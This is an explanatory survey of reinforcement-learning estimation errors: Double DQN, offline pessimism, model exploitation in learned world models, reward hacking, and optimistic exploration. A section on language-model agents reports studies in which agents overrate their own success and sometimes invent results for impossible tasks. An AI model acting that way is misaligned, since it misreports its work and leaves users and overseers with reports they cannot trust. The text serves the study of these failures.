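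*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) applied the idea to the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate values from the screen of an Atari game. DQN already kept an older copy of its network to make training more stable. In the new version, Double DQN, the current network picks the next action and the older copy estimates that action's value.

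"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" showed that overestimation can occur without random rewards or independent errors. Suppose m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero, with an average squared error of C. The highest estimate must be at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high. For example, if two estimates are off by +1 and −1, the higher one is too high by 1. In Atari games with almost no randomness, DQN's estimates were consistently above the rewards it went on to earn. In two games where the error became extreme, DQN's score fell when the overestimation began, while Double DQN learned much more steadily.

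Double DQN does not remove overestimation bias, because its two networks are too similar. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games. Their algorithm trains two value functions, each on values supplied by the other. It reduced overestimation in 42 games, scored higher than Double DQN in 47, and improved the combined score by 31%.

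A version with two completely separate networks often produced value estimates that were too low, and it improved the combined score by only 23%. Training those networks on separate stores of experience lowered the estimates further and made performance much worse. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that reducing overestimation does not necessarily improve play.

Clipped double Q-learning trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed data, describes it as widely used in actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses actions and another evaluates them. Nagarajan and colleagues credit two of these methods, TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic, with popularising it. For any given action, the lower of two unbiased, independent estimates is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low. This offsets some of the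 overestimation that comes from choosing the action with the highest estimate.

### Learning from a fixed record

All these agents could eventually find out that an action was bad by trying it. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed record of past decisions, such as driving logs or treatment records, and cannot run new trials.

Suppose an agent learns the two-road problem from a log of 100 trips, all by the ring road. It correctly values the ring road at −15. If its table of values started at 0, the direct road still has a value of 0, because no trip in the log used it. The agent therefore chooses the direct road, however likely it is to be blocked. This is even more optimistic than the free-space assumption, which would give the direct road a value of −10 because its length is 10.

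*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general problem of overrated actions. An action missing from the data keeps its initial value, and the maximum over actions selects it if that value happens to be high. A neural network can also give high values to actions unlike any in the data. Q-learning then copies those values back to earlier situations, and no trial corrects them.

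The usual remedy is pessimism, which scores an action near the bottom of its plausible range:

pessimistic value = estimate − Γ(s, a).

Pessimistic value iteration, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes to Jin, Yang and Wang, subtracts a penalty Γ at every step. The penalty is large where the record contains little relevant data. Because the method works backwards from the end, a doubtful action late in a route also lowers the value of the steps that lead to it.

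Suppose the penalty is 10/√n for a road with n recorded trips. Road A has 100 trips averaging 15 units, and road B has 4 trips averaging 12. Their pessimistic costs are 15 + 1 = 16 and 12 + 5 = 17, so the agent takes A. If B had 25 recorded trips with the same average, its pessimistic cost would be 12 + 2 = 14 and the agent would take B.

According to *A Tutorial*, conservative Q-learning instead pushes the value estimates down directly during training, and is one of the best-performing offline methods. Another group of methods limits the maximum to actions that appear in the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that this is also a form of pessimism. In the two-road log, this limit leaves only the ring road to choose from.

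### What the penalty guarantees

For a single choice, the main guarantee takes one line to prove. Write q for an action's true value and Q for its estimate, and suppose no estimate is off by more than its penalty Γ. Let a be the action with the highest pessimistic value and b any other action. Then

q(a) ≥ Q(a) − Γ(a) ≥ Q(b) − Γ(b) ≥ q(b) − 2Γ(b).

The agent therefore loses at most 2Γ(b) compared with choosing b. This limit depends on how much data there is about b, not about the alternatives. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate can lose up to Γ(a) + Γ(b), where a is the option it picks, and it tends to pick one with a large error.

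Over a sequence of decisions, the penalties along the comparison policy add up. A pessimistic agent can compete with any policy that the data covers well, a condition that *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls single-policy coverage. Guarantees without pessimism require good data on every policy under consideration. But if the log contains only the ring road, the guarantee is only that the pessimistic agent will do about as well as taking the ring road.

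The penalties must also be large enough to cover the errors, but if they are much larger, the agent may reject a good action that the data supports. In the example with 25 trips on road B, raising the penalty to 40/√n gives costs of 19 for A and 20 for B. The agent then takes A, which has a cost 3 higher per trip if the averages are right.

*Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) cites an earlier observation that sufficiently diverse data may reduce the need for pessimism. This fits the formula, because actions that the data covers well have small errors and need only a small penalty.

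### Language models that predict their own success

A language-model agent, which carries out tasks by writing commands or code, can also estimate an uncertain plan's chance of success. These estimates do not come from the Q-learning update, so maximisation bias need not explain their errors. But an overestimate can lead the agent to start a task it should have declined, an effect similar to that of underestimating the length of a road.

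*Blind Spots* (2026) asked three models to predict their success rates on computer tasks before acting. On two sets of tasks, the predictions of GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, were 13 and 15 percentage points too high. One small model's predictions were 22 and 24 points too high, and another's were 38 and 41 points too high. All three lowered their predictions on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

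Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected estimates during and after 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent running on the same model made each estimate. The averages, in per cent, were:

| Model | Actual success | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | After the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 |
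| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 |

Confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts, so the falling estimates are not good evidence of learning. An agent that gave up when its confidence dropped would have abandoned many good attempts along with the bad ones. Seeing the finished code raised confidence again, perhaps because the code looked plausible. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs, the share of failed tasks that it rated at least 70% likely to succeed dropped from 72% to 45%.

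*Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar gap on long tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, although only 31% of attempts succeeded. By the end, confidence had dropped to 65%.

Newer models have the same problem. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including some from the GPT-6.1 and Claude 5.5 families, on 100 tasks in simulated rooms. The models generally expected near-complete success at the start and lowered their forecasts as they worked, but still overestimated the result at the end. One cause was that they failed to notice setbacks. In one test, the simulator made the agent drop a piece of bread. The bread was in plain view on the floor, but the model concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread. When a model mistook an unchanged situation for progress and revised its forecast at the same time, its estimate of final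 completion rose by an average of 31 points.

### Whether failure corrects the estimates

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models learn from failure within a conversation. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain a dollar if it succeeded or lose a dollar if it failed. Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that the model could complete about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The model could still see earlier contracts and their outcomes.

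The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. If a model gives every contract a better than 50% chance of success, it accepts them all, even if it ranks the easy ones above the hard ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It was now declining some of the contracts it rated lowest, though it was no better at telling them apart. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Every model still predicted more than 50% success at the end. These models are now old, and the test prevented them from reasoning before they answered.

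Training on real outcomes had a larger effect. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its confidence c at every step, with a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the whole attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Honest estimates earn the most. If the chance of success is 0.3, a stated confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while 0.8 earns only 0.54. In a simulated household, training reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to below 0.12, without lowering the success rate. The agent mainly learned to recognise, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

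An agent may correctly identify an obstacle and still not change what it does. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave GPT-5.5 computer tasks that it could not properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but abandoned only 26 of those for the right reason and without inventing a result.

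Chen and colleagues then searched for instructions and control software that would make the agent stop when it should. On the tasks used for the search, the share of fully correct responses rose from 45% to 94%. But a similar search on customer-service tasks did not improve results on 32 new impossible tasks, and the agent's success on 32 new feasible ones fell from 59% to 28%.

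## Planning inside a learned model that is wrong

Some agents learn a world model, usually a neural network that predicts what each action leads to, and try out plans in the model before acting. This reduces the number of real trials they need, but the planner relies on the model's predictions even when they are wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can pass through part of a wall, the planner may plan a route through it. Choosing behaviour that does well in an agent's imperfect model but badly in the world is called model exploitation.

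An agent that uses the free-space assumption also plans in a wrong model, but the only errors in that model are missing obstacles. A learned model can be wrong wherever its training data were thin or faulty, and a search for the shortest predicted route tends to find those places. Suppose one candidate plan in a hundred uses the false door, and such plans always look shortest. A planner that compares 10 random candidates has about a 10% chance of including one and so choosing it. With 100 candidates the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost 100%.

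### The agent that made fireballs vanish

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent inside a learned copy of a scene from the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network on them to predict what would happen next, including whether the player would die. They then searched for the controller that survived longest in the network's version of the game.

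In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing, or that made fireballs disappear as they formed. These tricks worked only in the model. Ha and Schmidhuber made them less reliable by raising the model's "temperature", which adds randomness to its predictions:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
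| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the agents with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so agents needed no trick to survive. Too much randomness was also a problem, because it made the model too hard to learn in.

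### When a longer search gives a worse plan

Current world models are far larger, and many predict a compressed description of future camera images. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested several of them with a common planner, the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw 300 random action sequences.
2. Use the model to predict where each one ends, and score it by how close that is to an image of the goal.
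3. Keep the best 30 and draw the next 300 from a distribution fitted to them.
4. After 30 rounds, use the average of the final distribution as the plan.

In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. Tian and colleagues planned with a model called DINO-WM on 148 problems and ran the plan from every round in the simulator. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In one problem, the plan from round 10 reached the goal, but the plan from round 30 ended on the wrong side of the wall, although the model predicted success.

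Tian and colleagues also compared predicted and true costs among the candidates in a round. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates was real at round 10, but only 44% was by round 20. The early rounds had presumably removed the clearly bad plans, so the planner was choosing among similar candidates largely by the model's errors.

The errors in Wall came from incorrect position labels in the training data. In the training images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the labels recorded only one. Retraining the model on corrected labels raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 82%. The original model's error on held-out data had looked normal because those data had the same incorrect labels.

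Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

More search can also help. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) used a related model, JEPA-WM, to push a block into place. Success rose from 12.5% with 5 rounds of 64 candidates to 67.4% with 30 rounds of 300. On Wall, a separately trained version of DINO-WM improved from 16% to 65%. These results are compatible with those of Tian and colleagues, who also found that success on Wall rose at first. Zhang and Li compared only two search sizes, so they would have missed any peak between the two.

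Replanning limits the damage when the agent can recover from a bad start. In a maze task, Zhang and Li's agent succeeded 77% of the time when it followed one plan to the end and 91% when it replanned. On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues' agent reached 88% with a second plan and only 10 rounds of search per plan.

### Ranking two policies in opposite order

Bhamidipaty and colleagues study how far such failures are avoidable in principle in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). Write J(π) for the average total reward of policy π in the world and M(π) for its average total reward in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

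J(π) > J(π′) but M(π′) > M(π).

The definition concerns how the model ranks policies, not how accurate its predictions are. In the two-road example, the free-space assumption underestimates the cost of the direct road at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.5, but it ranks the two roads in the wrong order only at p = 0.5.

The main theorem states that, on any set of policies that contains an open set, every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent models is exploitable. A model is trivial if every policy has the same value in it. Two models are equivalent if all policies rank in the same order in both. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy together with all the policies that differ from it only slightly in their action probabilities.

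For example, suppose a policy includes two probabilities, x and y. Near the current policy, its value in the world rises by 3 per unit of x and 1 per unit of y, while its value in the model rises by 1 per unit of x and 3 per unit of y. Raising either probability alone increases the value in both. But raising x by 0.01 and lowering y by 0.02 changes the value by 0.03 − 0.02 = +0.01 in the world and 0.01 − 0.06 = −0.05 in the model. The new policy is therefore better than the old one in the world but worse in the model.

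The same step works wherever the direction of fastest improvement differs between the world and the model. The only other case is that the two directions agree throughout the open set. The value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to all policies. The world and the model would then be equivalent, which the theorem rules out.

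Much of this conclusion follows directly from the conditions. Two models that are not equivalent must rank some pair of policies differently. Either they prefer opposite policies, which is a reversal, or one model rates the two policies as equal while the other prefers one of them. The theorem adds that, on a rich set of policies, the second case never occurs without a reversal on another pair.

The theorem still holds when the agent is restricted to policies within any fixed margin of the best, or to nearly deterministic ones. But it shows only that a reversed pair exists, not that a planner will find it or that the difference in value is large enough to matter. It also covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions.

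### The link to reward hacking

Reward hacking is the corresponding problem when the reward is wrong instead of the model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use a definition from earlier work, in which two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. They show that every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking.

The construction counts how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. Suppose the better policy makes 8 visits to place A and 2 to place B, while the worse one makes 3 and 7. The new reward for each place is the worse policy's visits minus the better one's, which gives −5 per visit to A and +5 per visit to B. The better policy then earns −40 + 10 = −30 and the worse one earns −15 + 35 = 20, so the new reward ranks them in the wrong order, just as the faulty model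 did. The link is only mathematical, and nobody would choose such a reward in practice.

An error about the agent's surroundings cannot always have the same effect as a change of reward function. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for pressing a left button and another gives 1 for pressing a right button, wherever the agent is. The two functions rank "always left" and "always right" in opposite order. But the agent's surroundings don't affect the reward from either policy, so no error about them could reverse the order.

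Reward functions and world models also differ when the list of policies is finite. Under mild conditions, some non-trivial reward function always ranks the policies differently from the true one without reversing any pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no such guarantee for world models. In their counterexample, however, every possible model ranks the three policies correctly, so a planner choosing among them could not go wrong.

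### How far ahead it is safe to plan

Since small reversals may not matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also ask when every reversal must be small. They call two models ε-exploitable if a different policy scores higher in each, by more than ε. The answer depends on the model error δ, the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any outcome of a single action. It also depends on the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that count when the discount factor is γ.

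If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, no reversal exceeds ε as long as the effective horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

The formula follows from a limit on how much a policy's value can differ between the two models. With an effective horizon of h, the difference is at most

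h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

If two policies swap rank between the two models, with a gap of more than ε in each, then the value of at least one policy must differ by more than ε between the models. The safe horizon is the horizon at which the limit on this difference equals ε.

Some worlds reach the limit exactly. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a trap, where it earns nothing more. Action A is safe, and action B leads to the trap with probability 0.01 each time, but the agent's model has the two swapped. With an effective horizon of 11, always taking A earns 11 and always taking B earns 11/1.1 = 10. The agent picks B because of the model error, and so loses 1. With an effective horizon of 100, it would lose 49.7 out of a possible 100 from the same error.

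Most reversals are smaller than this limit. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the two in small examples with a discount factor of 0.9, where the highest possible total is 10. For one pair of models, the largest reversal was 0.66 and the limit was 8.79. For another pair, the largest reversal was 4.35 and the limit was 8.52.

The formula is hard to apply to a learned model because δ is the model's largest error on any move. If the model is completely wrong about a single move missing from the data, δ = 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is only 2 steps, even if no sensible policy would make that move. Practical remedies are therefore meant to keep the agent away from moves that the model predicts badly.

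### Penalising moves the data do not cover

To find those moves, many methods use an ensemble, a group of models that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. Training pulls their predictions together where data are plentiful, but the predictions tend to differ where data are thin because little constrains them. In an example in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, an ensemble was trained on records from only one of two slot machines. Its members disagreed roughly ten times as much about the unrecorded machine as about the recorded one.

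Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

penalised reward = reward − λ × uncertainty.

This is pessimism of the kind used for action values, applied inside a model. The user sets its strength through λ.

If the penalty is always at least as large as the harm the model's error could do, the penalised total never exceeds the true one on average. In practice, Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts for its own output, and they acknowledge that this measure has no such guarantee. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes disagreement between the models as the typical measure in such methods.

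Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 sets of recorded data from simulated walking and running robots, with scores scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. MOPO averaged 36.7. MBPO, the method it builds on, has no penalty and averaged 23.5. MOPO did better on 11 of the 12 sets, but on the other it scored 23.7 and MBPO scored 56.0. Scores also varied widely between training runs.

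The penalty still lets the agent go beyond what it has seen. In another test, the data came from a robot learning to run, but the task was to jump while running. The best recorded attempt was worth 1,809 points on the new task. MOPO averaged 4,017 and MBPO averaged 2,971.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a sharp cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. If any two models in the ensemble disagree about a move by more than a threshold, the method counts that move as unknown. In the agent's model, every unknown move leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step. (R-max, a method for exploration, does the opposite and treats unknown moves as highly rewarding.) MOPO's penalty lets an agent take one doubtful step and return to familiar ground, but under MOReL the agent can't return if that step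 counts as unknown.

The guaranteed limit on the loss depends on errors in the model of known moves and on how soon the best policy would make an unknown move. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unknown move after 10 steps has a weight of 0.90, and one after 500 steps less than 0.01. If the only good route crosses unrecorded ground near the start, the guarantee is almost useless.

MOReL averaged 64.4 on the same benchmark as MOPO. An agent trained without protection in the same kind of model often did well at first, but its performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of improvement. MOReL's learning was much steadier. These results may not test the published method exactly, because *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the HALT state does not appear in MOReL's code and that the penalty there seems to differ significantly from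 the one in the MOReL paper.

### Trusting the model for only a few steps

Small errors add up when a model bases predictions on its own earlier predictions. If each step has a 1% chance of a serious error, a 5-step prediction contains at least one about 5% of the time, and a 100-step prediction about 63% of the time. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (Lo, Roice and colleagues, 2024) notes that long predictions often reach states that cannot exist, and that planning with learned models is often worse than Double DQN, which uses no model.

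MBPO, which Janner and colleagues introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), limits these errors with short rollouts. Each rollout starts from a state the agent actually visited and uses the model to predict a few steps under the current policy, and MBPO trains on the result. Rollouts that are too short also have a drawback, because the real states come from older policies and are a poor guide to where the current policy leads. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, some rollout length above zero is best if the model is accurate enough.

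Short rollouts still let the agent take distant rewards into account, because the agent adds an estimated value at the end of each one. Lowering the discount factor shortens the planning horizon itself, which reduces the possible damage from model errors. But with an effective horizon of 11, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of only 0.00007, so the agent would have almost no reason to set out for a distant goal.

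Recent results are evidence against preferring short rollouts. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* describes NEUBAY, which often predicts 64 to 512 steps ahead and stops early if the predictions of the models in its ensemble differ too much. The value estimate added at the end of a short rollout may be too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, this estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but 8% after 256, so a longer rollout relies less on it.

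NEUBAY does not penalise uncertainty, yet it matched leading pessimistic methods overall on 33 datasets and set new records on seven. It did best on datasets where the recorded behaviour was poor, or was of medium quality and covered a moderate range of situations. An agent gains little from caution that keeps it close to poor behaviour.

### Results in large world models

Ensembles helped less on Wall than the older results might suggest. Tian and colleagues raised success from 39% to 61% by penalising disagreement among five versions of DINO-WM's predictor, but they reached 82% by correcting the labels. One likely reason is that all five versions learned from the same faulty labels. Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal missing data, but it can't reveal a mistake that every member makes.

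Checking whether the predicted future looked normal did not help much either. The predicted cost and the distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example were both hardly better than chance at separating failing plans from successful ones. The planner had already selected plans whose predicted endings looked like the goal.

Tian and colleagues' own remedy compares the plan with its predicted result. The model predicts one state for every five actions. A small extra network uses two successive states to estimate the sum of the five actions between them. If the planned actions have a different sum, the planner penalizes the plan. This raised success to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. It added at most 3.1% to planning time.

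This check did not significantly improve the six planners that seldom lost good plans, and for one of them success fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first running a planner on about 50 problems, executing its plan after every round, and counting the problems it solves in one round but fails in a later one.

A planner can also search only near familiar actions. *Back on Track* (2026) samples plans around the action that a robot's existing policy would take, and reports that this reduces model exploitation without eliminating it. But *SAFER* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, argues that keeping an agent where its model is reliable gives up any improvement beyond that region.

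Retraining the model on the planner's failures removes some of the model's errors. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a model predicted that a cube would attach to a robot arm even when the gripper had missed it. A better search could not fix this. The researchers ran the trained planner, added its failures to the model's training data, and retrained both the model and the planner. On harder problems, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The method requires trials in which failure does little harm, and the researchers could not say when the planner would start exploiting the model's errors again.

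## When optimism pays

Retraining a world model on its planner's failures works when failures do little harm and later plans can use what the model learns. Under the same conditions, an agent can learn efficiently by deliberately overestimating the value of whatever it has not tried. Reinforcement learning researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty.

### Earning or learning

Researchers had long used optimism as a handy trick when Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, gave it a formal justification. Their algorithm works as follows:

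1. Mark every action in every situation as unknown. In the agent's model, an unknown action leads to an imaginary state that pays the highest possible reward for ever.
2. Compute the best plan for the next T steps in this model.
3. Follow the plan for T steps or until an action becomes known, recording what each action earned and where it led.
4. Once the agent has tried an action in a situation often enough, mark it as known and replace the imaginary outcome with the recorded one.
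5. Go back to step 2.

The agent never decides whether to explore. It always follows the plan that looks best, and unknown actions look very good. Write V for the average reward it really earns over T steps, V* for the best average it could earn, R for the highest possible reward, and q for the probability that it takes an unknown action during those steps. If the model is right about the known actions, then

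V ≥ (value of the plan in the model) − q × R ≥ V* − q × R.

The first step holds because the model and the world differ only on paths that include an unknown action, and they differ by at most R on those paths. The second step holds because the model never underestimates an action's value, so its best plan scores at least V*.

So an agent that earns much less than it could has a good chance of learning something. If R = 1 and the agent falls 0.1 short of the best average, it has at least a 10% chance of taking an unknown action in those T steps.

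With 10 situations, 3 actions in each, and 50 trials needed before an action counts as known, the agent can take unknown actions at most 1,500 times. On average, it can therefore have at most 15,000 runs of T steps that fall short by 0.1 or more, however long it operates. The proof that D* reaches its goal relies on a similar count.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average reward comes within 2ε of the best achievable. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in the number of situations and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and T, the time a good policy needs for its average reward to settle. The result also covers games against an opponent. If the opponent keeps the agent away from unknown actions, the agent stays where its model is right and gets the reward it expected.

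With 10 situations, T = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the proof requires 64 billion trials of an action before it counts as known. A designer can choose a much lower number, but then the proof no longer applies. Brafman and Tennenholtz wrote that they had little intuition about how well R-max would do in practice.

### A bonus for options seldom tried

The simplest setting for the same idea is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. An agent chooses again and again among options with unknown average payoffs, and sees only the payoff of the option it picks. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, studied a rule called UCB1, for payoffs between 0 and 1. The agent tries each option once, then always picks the one with the highest value of

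average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of plays and n is the number of plays of that option. UCT uses a bonus of this kind in its simulated trips.

The usual measure of success is regret, the expected loss compared with always playing the best option. If an option is worse than the best by Δ on average, it contributes at most

(8 ln n)/Δ + 4.3Δ

to the regret of UCB1 after n plays in total. Suppose two options pay 0.9 and 0.6 on average. After 100,000 plays, the regret is at most 308, while choosing at random would lose 15,000. After 1,000 plays the limit is about 185, which is more than the 150 that random choice would lose, so it says nothing useful that early.

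The limit holds because a poor option's bonus shrinks as the agent plays it. After 8 ln n/Δ² plays, or about 1,023 in the example, the bonus is at most Δ/2. The agent can then prefer the poor option to the best one only if the average for one of them is off by more than that option's bonus. The probability of an error that large is at most 1/t⁴ for each average, so these errors add only a constant to the limit.

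Lai and Robbins had proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically, so no rule can improve on UCB1 by more than a constant factor. Logarithmic regret is also possible without optimism. Auer and colleagues tested a rule that picks a random option with probability proportional to 1/t. When well tuned, it did best in most of their experiments, but it did much worse when poorly tuned.

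### How many trips justify an attempt

In the two-road example, the agent has only one thing to learn, which is whether the direct road is open. Suppose the state of the road is permanent and the agent will make n trips. If the road is open, trying it saves 5 on every trip, including the first. If it is blocked, the first trip costs 31 instead of 15, and the agent takes the ring road from then on. Trying the direct road is worthwhile if

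(1 − p) × 5n > 16p, or n > 3.2p/(1 − p).

| Probability of a blockage | Trips that make an attempt worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 317 |

An agent that doesn't know p has an even better reason to try the direct road. If it does, it loses at most 16 in total compared with a traveller who knew the state of the road all along. If it never tries and the road is open, it loses 5 per trip, or 5,000 over 1,000 trips. The case for optimism is strongest here because the loss from never trying grows with every trip, while the loss from a wrong guess is fixed.

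The agent also has to care about later trips. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that an agent that discounts future rewards cannot fully recover its early losses. If each trip counts γ times as much as the one before, the total saving on an open road is 5/(1 − γ) instead of 5n. At p = 0.5, an attempt is worthwhile only if γ exceeds 0.69, even if the trips never end.

For optimism to pay, what the agent learns must also stay true. If new snow falls every night, an agent that finds the road blocked today learns nothing about tomorrow's road except how often it is blocked. If the agent starts each morning with the free-space assumption, it loses an average of 5.5 per trip at p = 0.5, no matter how many trips it makes.

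Optimism helps only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. If the road hides a pit and a fall carries a penalty of 1,000 units, a failed attempt adds 993 units to the trip instead of 16, and at p = 0.5 the agent needs 199 trips to justify trying the road. If a fall would end all the agent's later trips, having many trips ahead is a reason not to try.

Finally, the agent has to find out what went wrong. R-max assumes that the agent always recognises its situation and sees what each action earned. If a faulty sensor reports an open road as blocked, the first trip takes 31 and every later one takes 5 more than necessary. Optimism doesn't correct the error, because the agent no longer treats the road as unknown.

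### Learning which blockages occur together

Many blockages are temporary and follow patterns across days. *LAMP* (Tsang, Walker et al., 2020) studies a robot that repeats the same trip through a building where certain combinations of blockages recur. In one example, the right door is always closed when the left door is closed. An optimistic robot that finds the left door closed goes to the right one every time, while a robot that remembers earlier trips can learn to take another route.

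After each trip, the robot compares a map of what it saw with its stored maps. If the new map contradicts none of the observations in a stored one, the robot merges the two. Otherwise, it stores the new map separately. It estimates the probability of each map from the number of trips that fitted it. Before the next trip, it uses MacDonald and Smith's method for a known list of maps to decide where to look and which way to go.

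The robot is optimistic in two situations. It treats any passage it has never checked on a stored map as open, so it tries the passage if that would shorten the trip. If what it sees matches none of its maps, it follows the optimistic policy to the goal and stores what it finds. A wrong guess therefore causes one detour, which the robot does not repeat when it recognises the same map.

Tsang and colleagues tested the method on the floor plan of a grocery store with three sets of recurring blockages. They ran 100 series of 100 trips on each. The average costs, as percentages of the shortest open route, were:

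| Set of blockages | Optimistic | UCT | LAMP, all trips | LAMP, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 218 | 218 | 129 | 117 |
| Second | 110 | 114 | 100 | 100 |
| Third | 123 | 129 | 107 | 104 |

UCT did worse in the grocery store than in Eyerich and colleagues' tests. In the store, it had to learn the probabilities, treated each passage as independent of the others, and used only 100 simulated trips instead of 10,000. The results therefore support learning the pattern of blockages more strongly than they count against UCT.

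In a simulated office with 32 combinations of obstacles, LAMP shortened trips by 20% to 30%. The gains were smaller on a real robot, which made two series of ten trips. With LAMP, its trips averaged 35.4 metres in the first series, compared with 39.5 with ordinary replanning, and 44.3 metres in the second, compared with 46.6.

In the second series, the robot misjudged at least one passage on seven of the ten trips because it was often wrong about its own position. It made no such mistake on the sixth trip, but it travelled 45.4 metres, compared with 10.1 metres for ordinary replanning, because its earlier errors had left it with a false map. Two short series are too few to measure the average benefit, but this trip shows that mapping errors from earlier trips can make a later one much longer.

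LAMP can also become too pessimistic. After an unlucky run of closures, the robot may rate a passage so poorly that it never tries it again. The same can happen in a version of the two-road example with new snow every night and p = 0.1. An agent that relies on raw frequencies and finds the road blocked on its first attempt will estimate p as 1. It will then always take the ring road, losing an average of 2.9 per trip. A UCB1-style bonus prevents this because it slowly grows for the road the agent isn't using. Tsang and colleagues suggest forgetting old observations instead.

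### Replaying trips with other planners

A robot can also use optimism to choose among whole planners. Paudel and Stein's robot had to discover, over 100 trips, which of four planners (the optimistic one and three learned ones) suited the buildings it was in. Because the aim is low cost, the bandit rule picks the planner with the lowest value of

average cost so far − 100 × √(ln k / n),

where k is the number of trips so far and n is the number made with that planner.

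Learning this way can add a lot of travel, because a single trip with a planner trained in the wrong kind of maze can be hundreds of units longer than one with the best planner. Paudel and Stein therefore let the robot replay each finished trip in simulation with the planners it did not use. If a replayed planner would send the robot into space it never saw, the program assumes that the robot would have reached the goal by the shortest route that could exist there. This gives a lower limit on how far the robot would have travelled with that planner.

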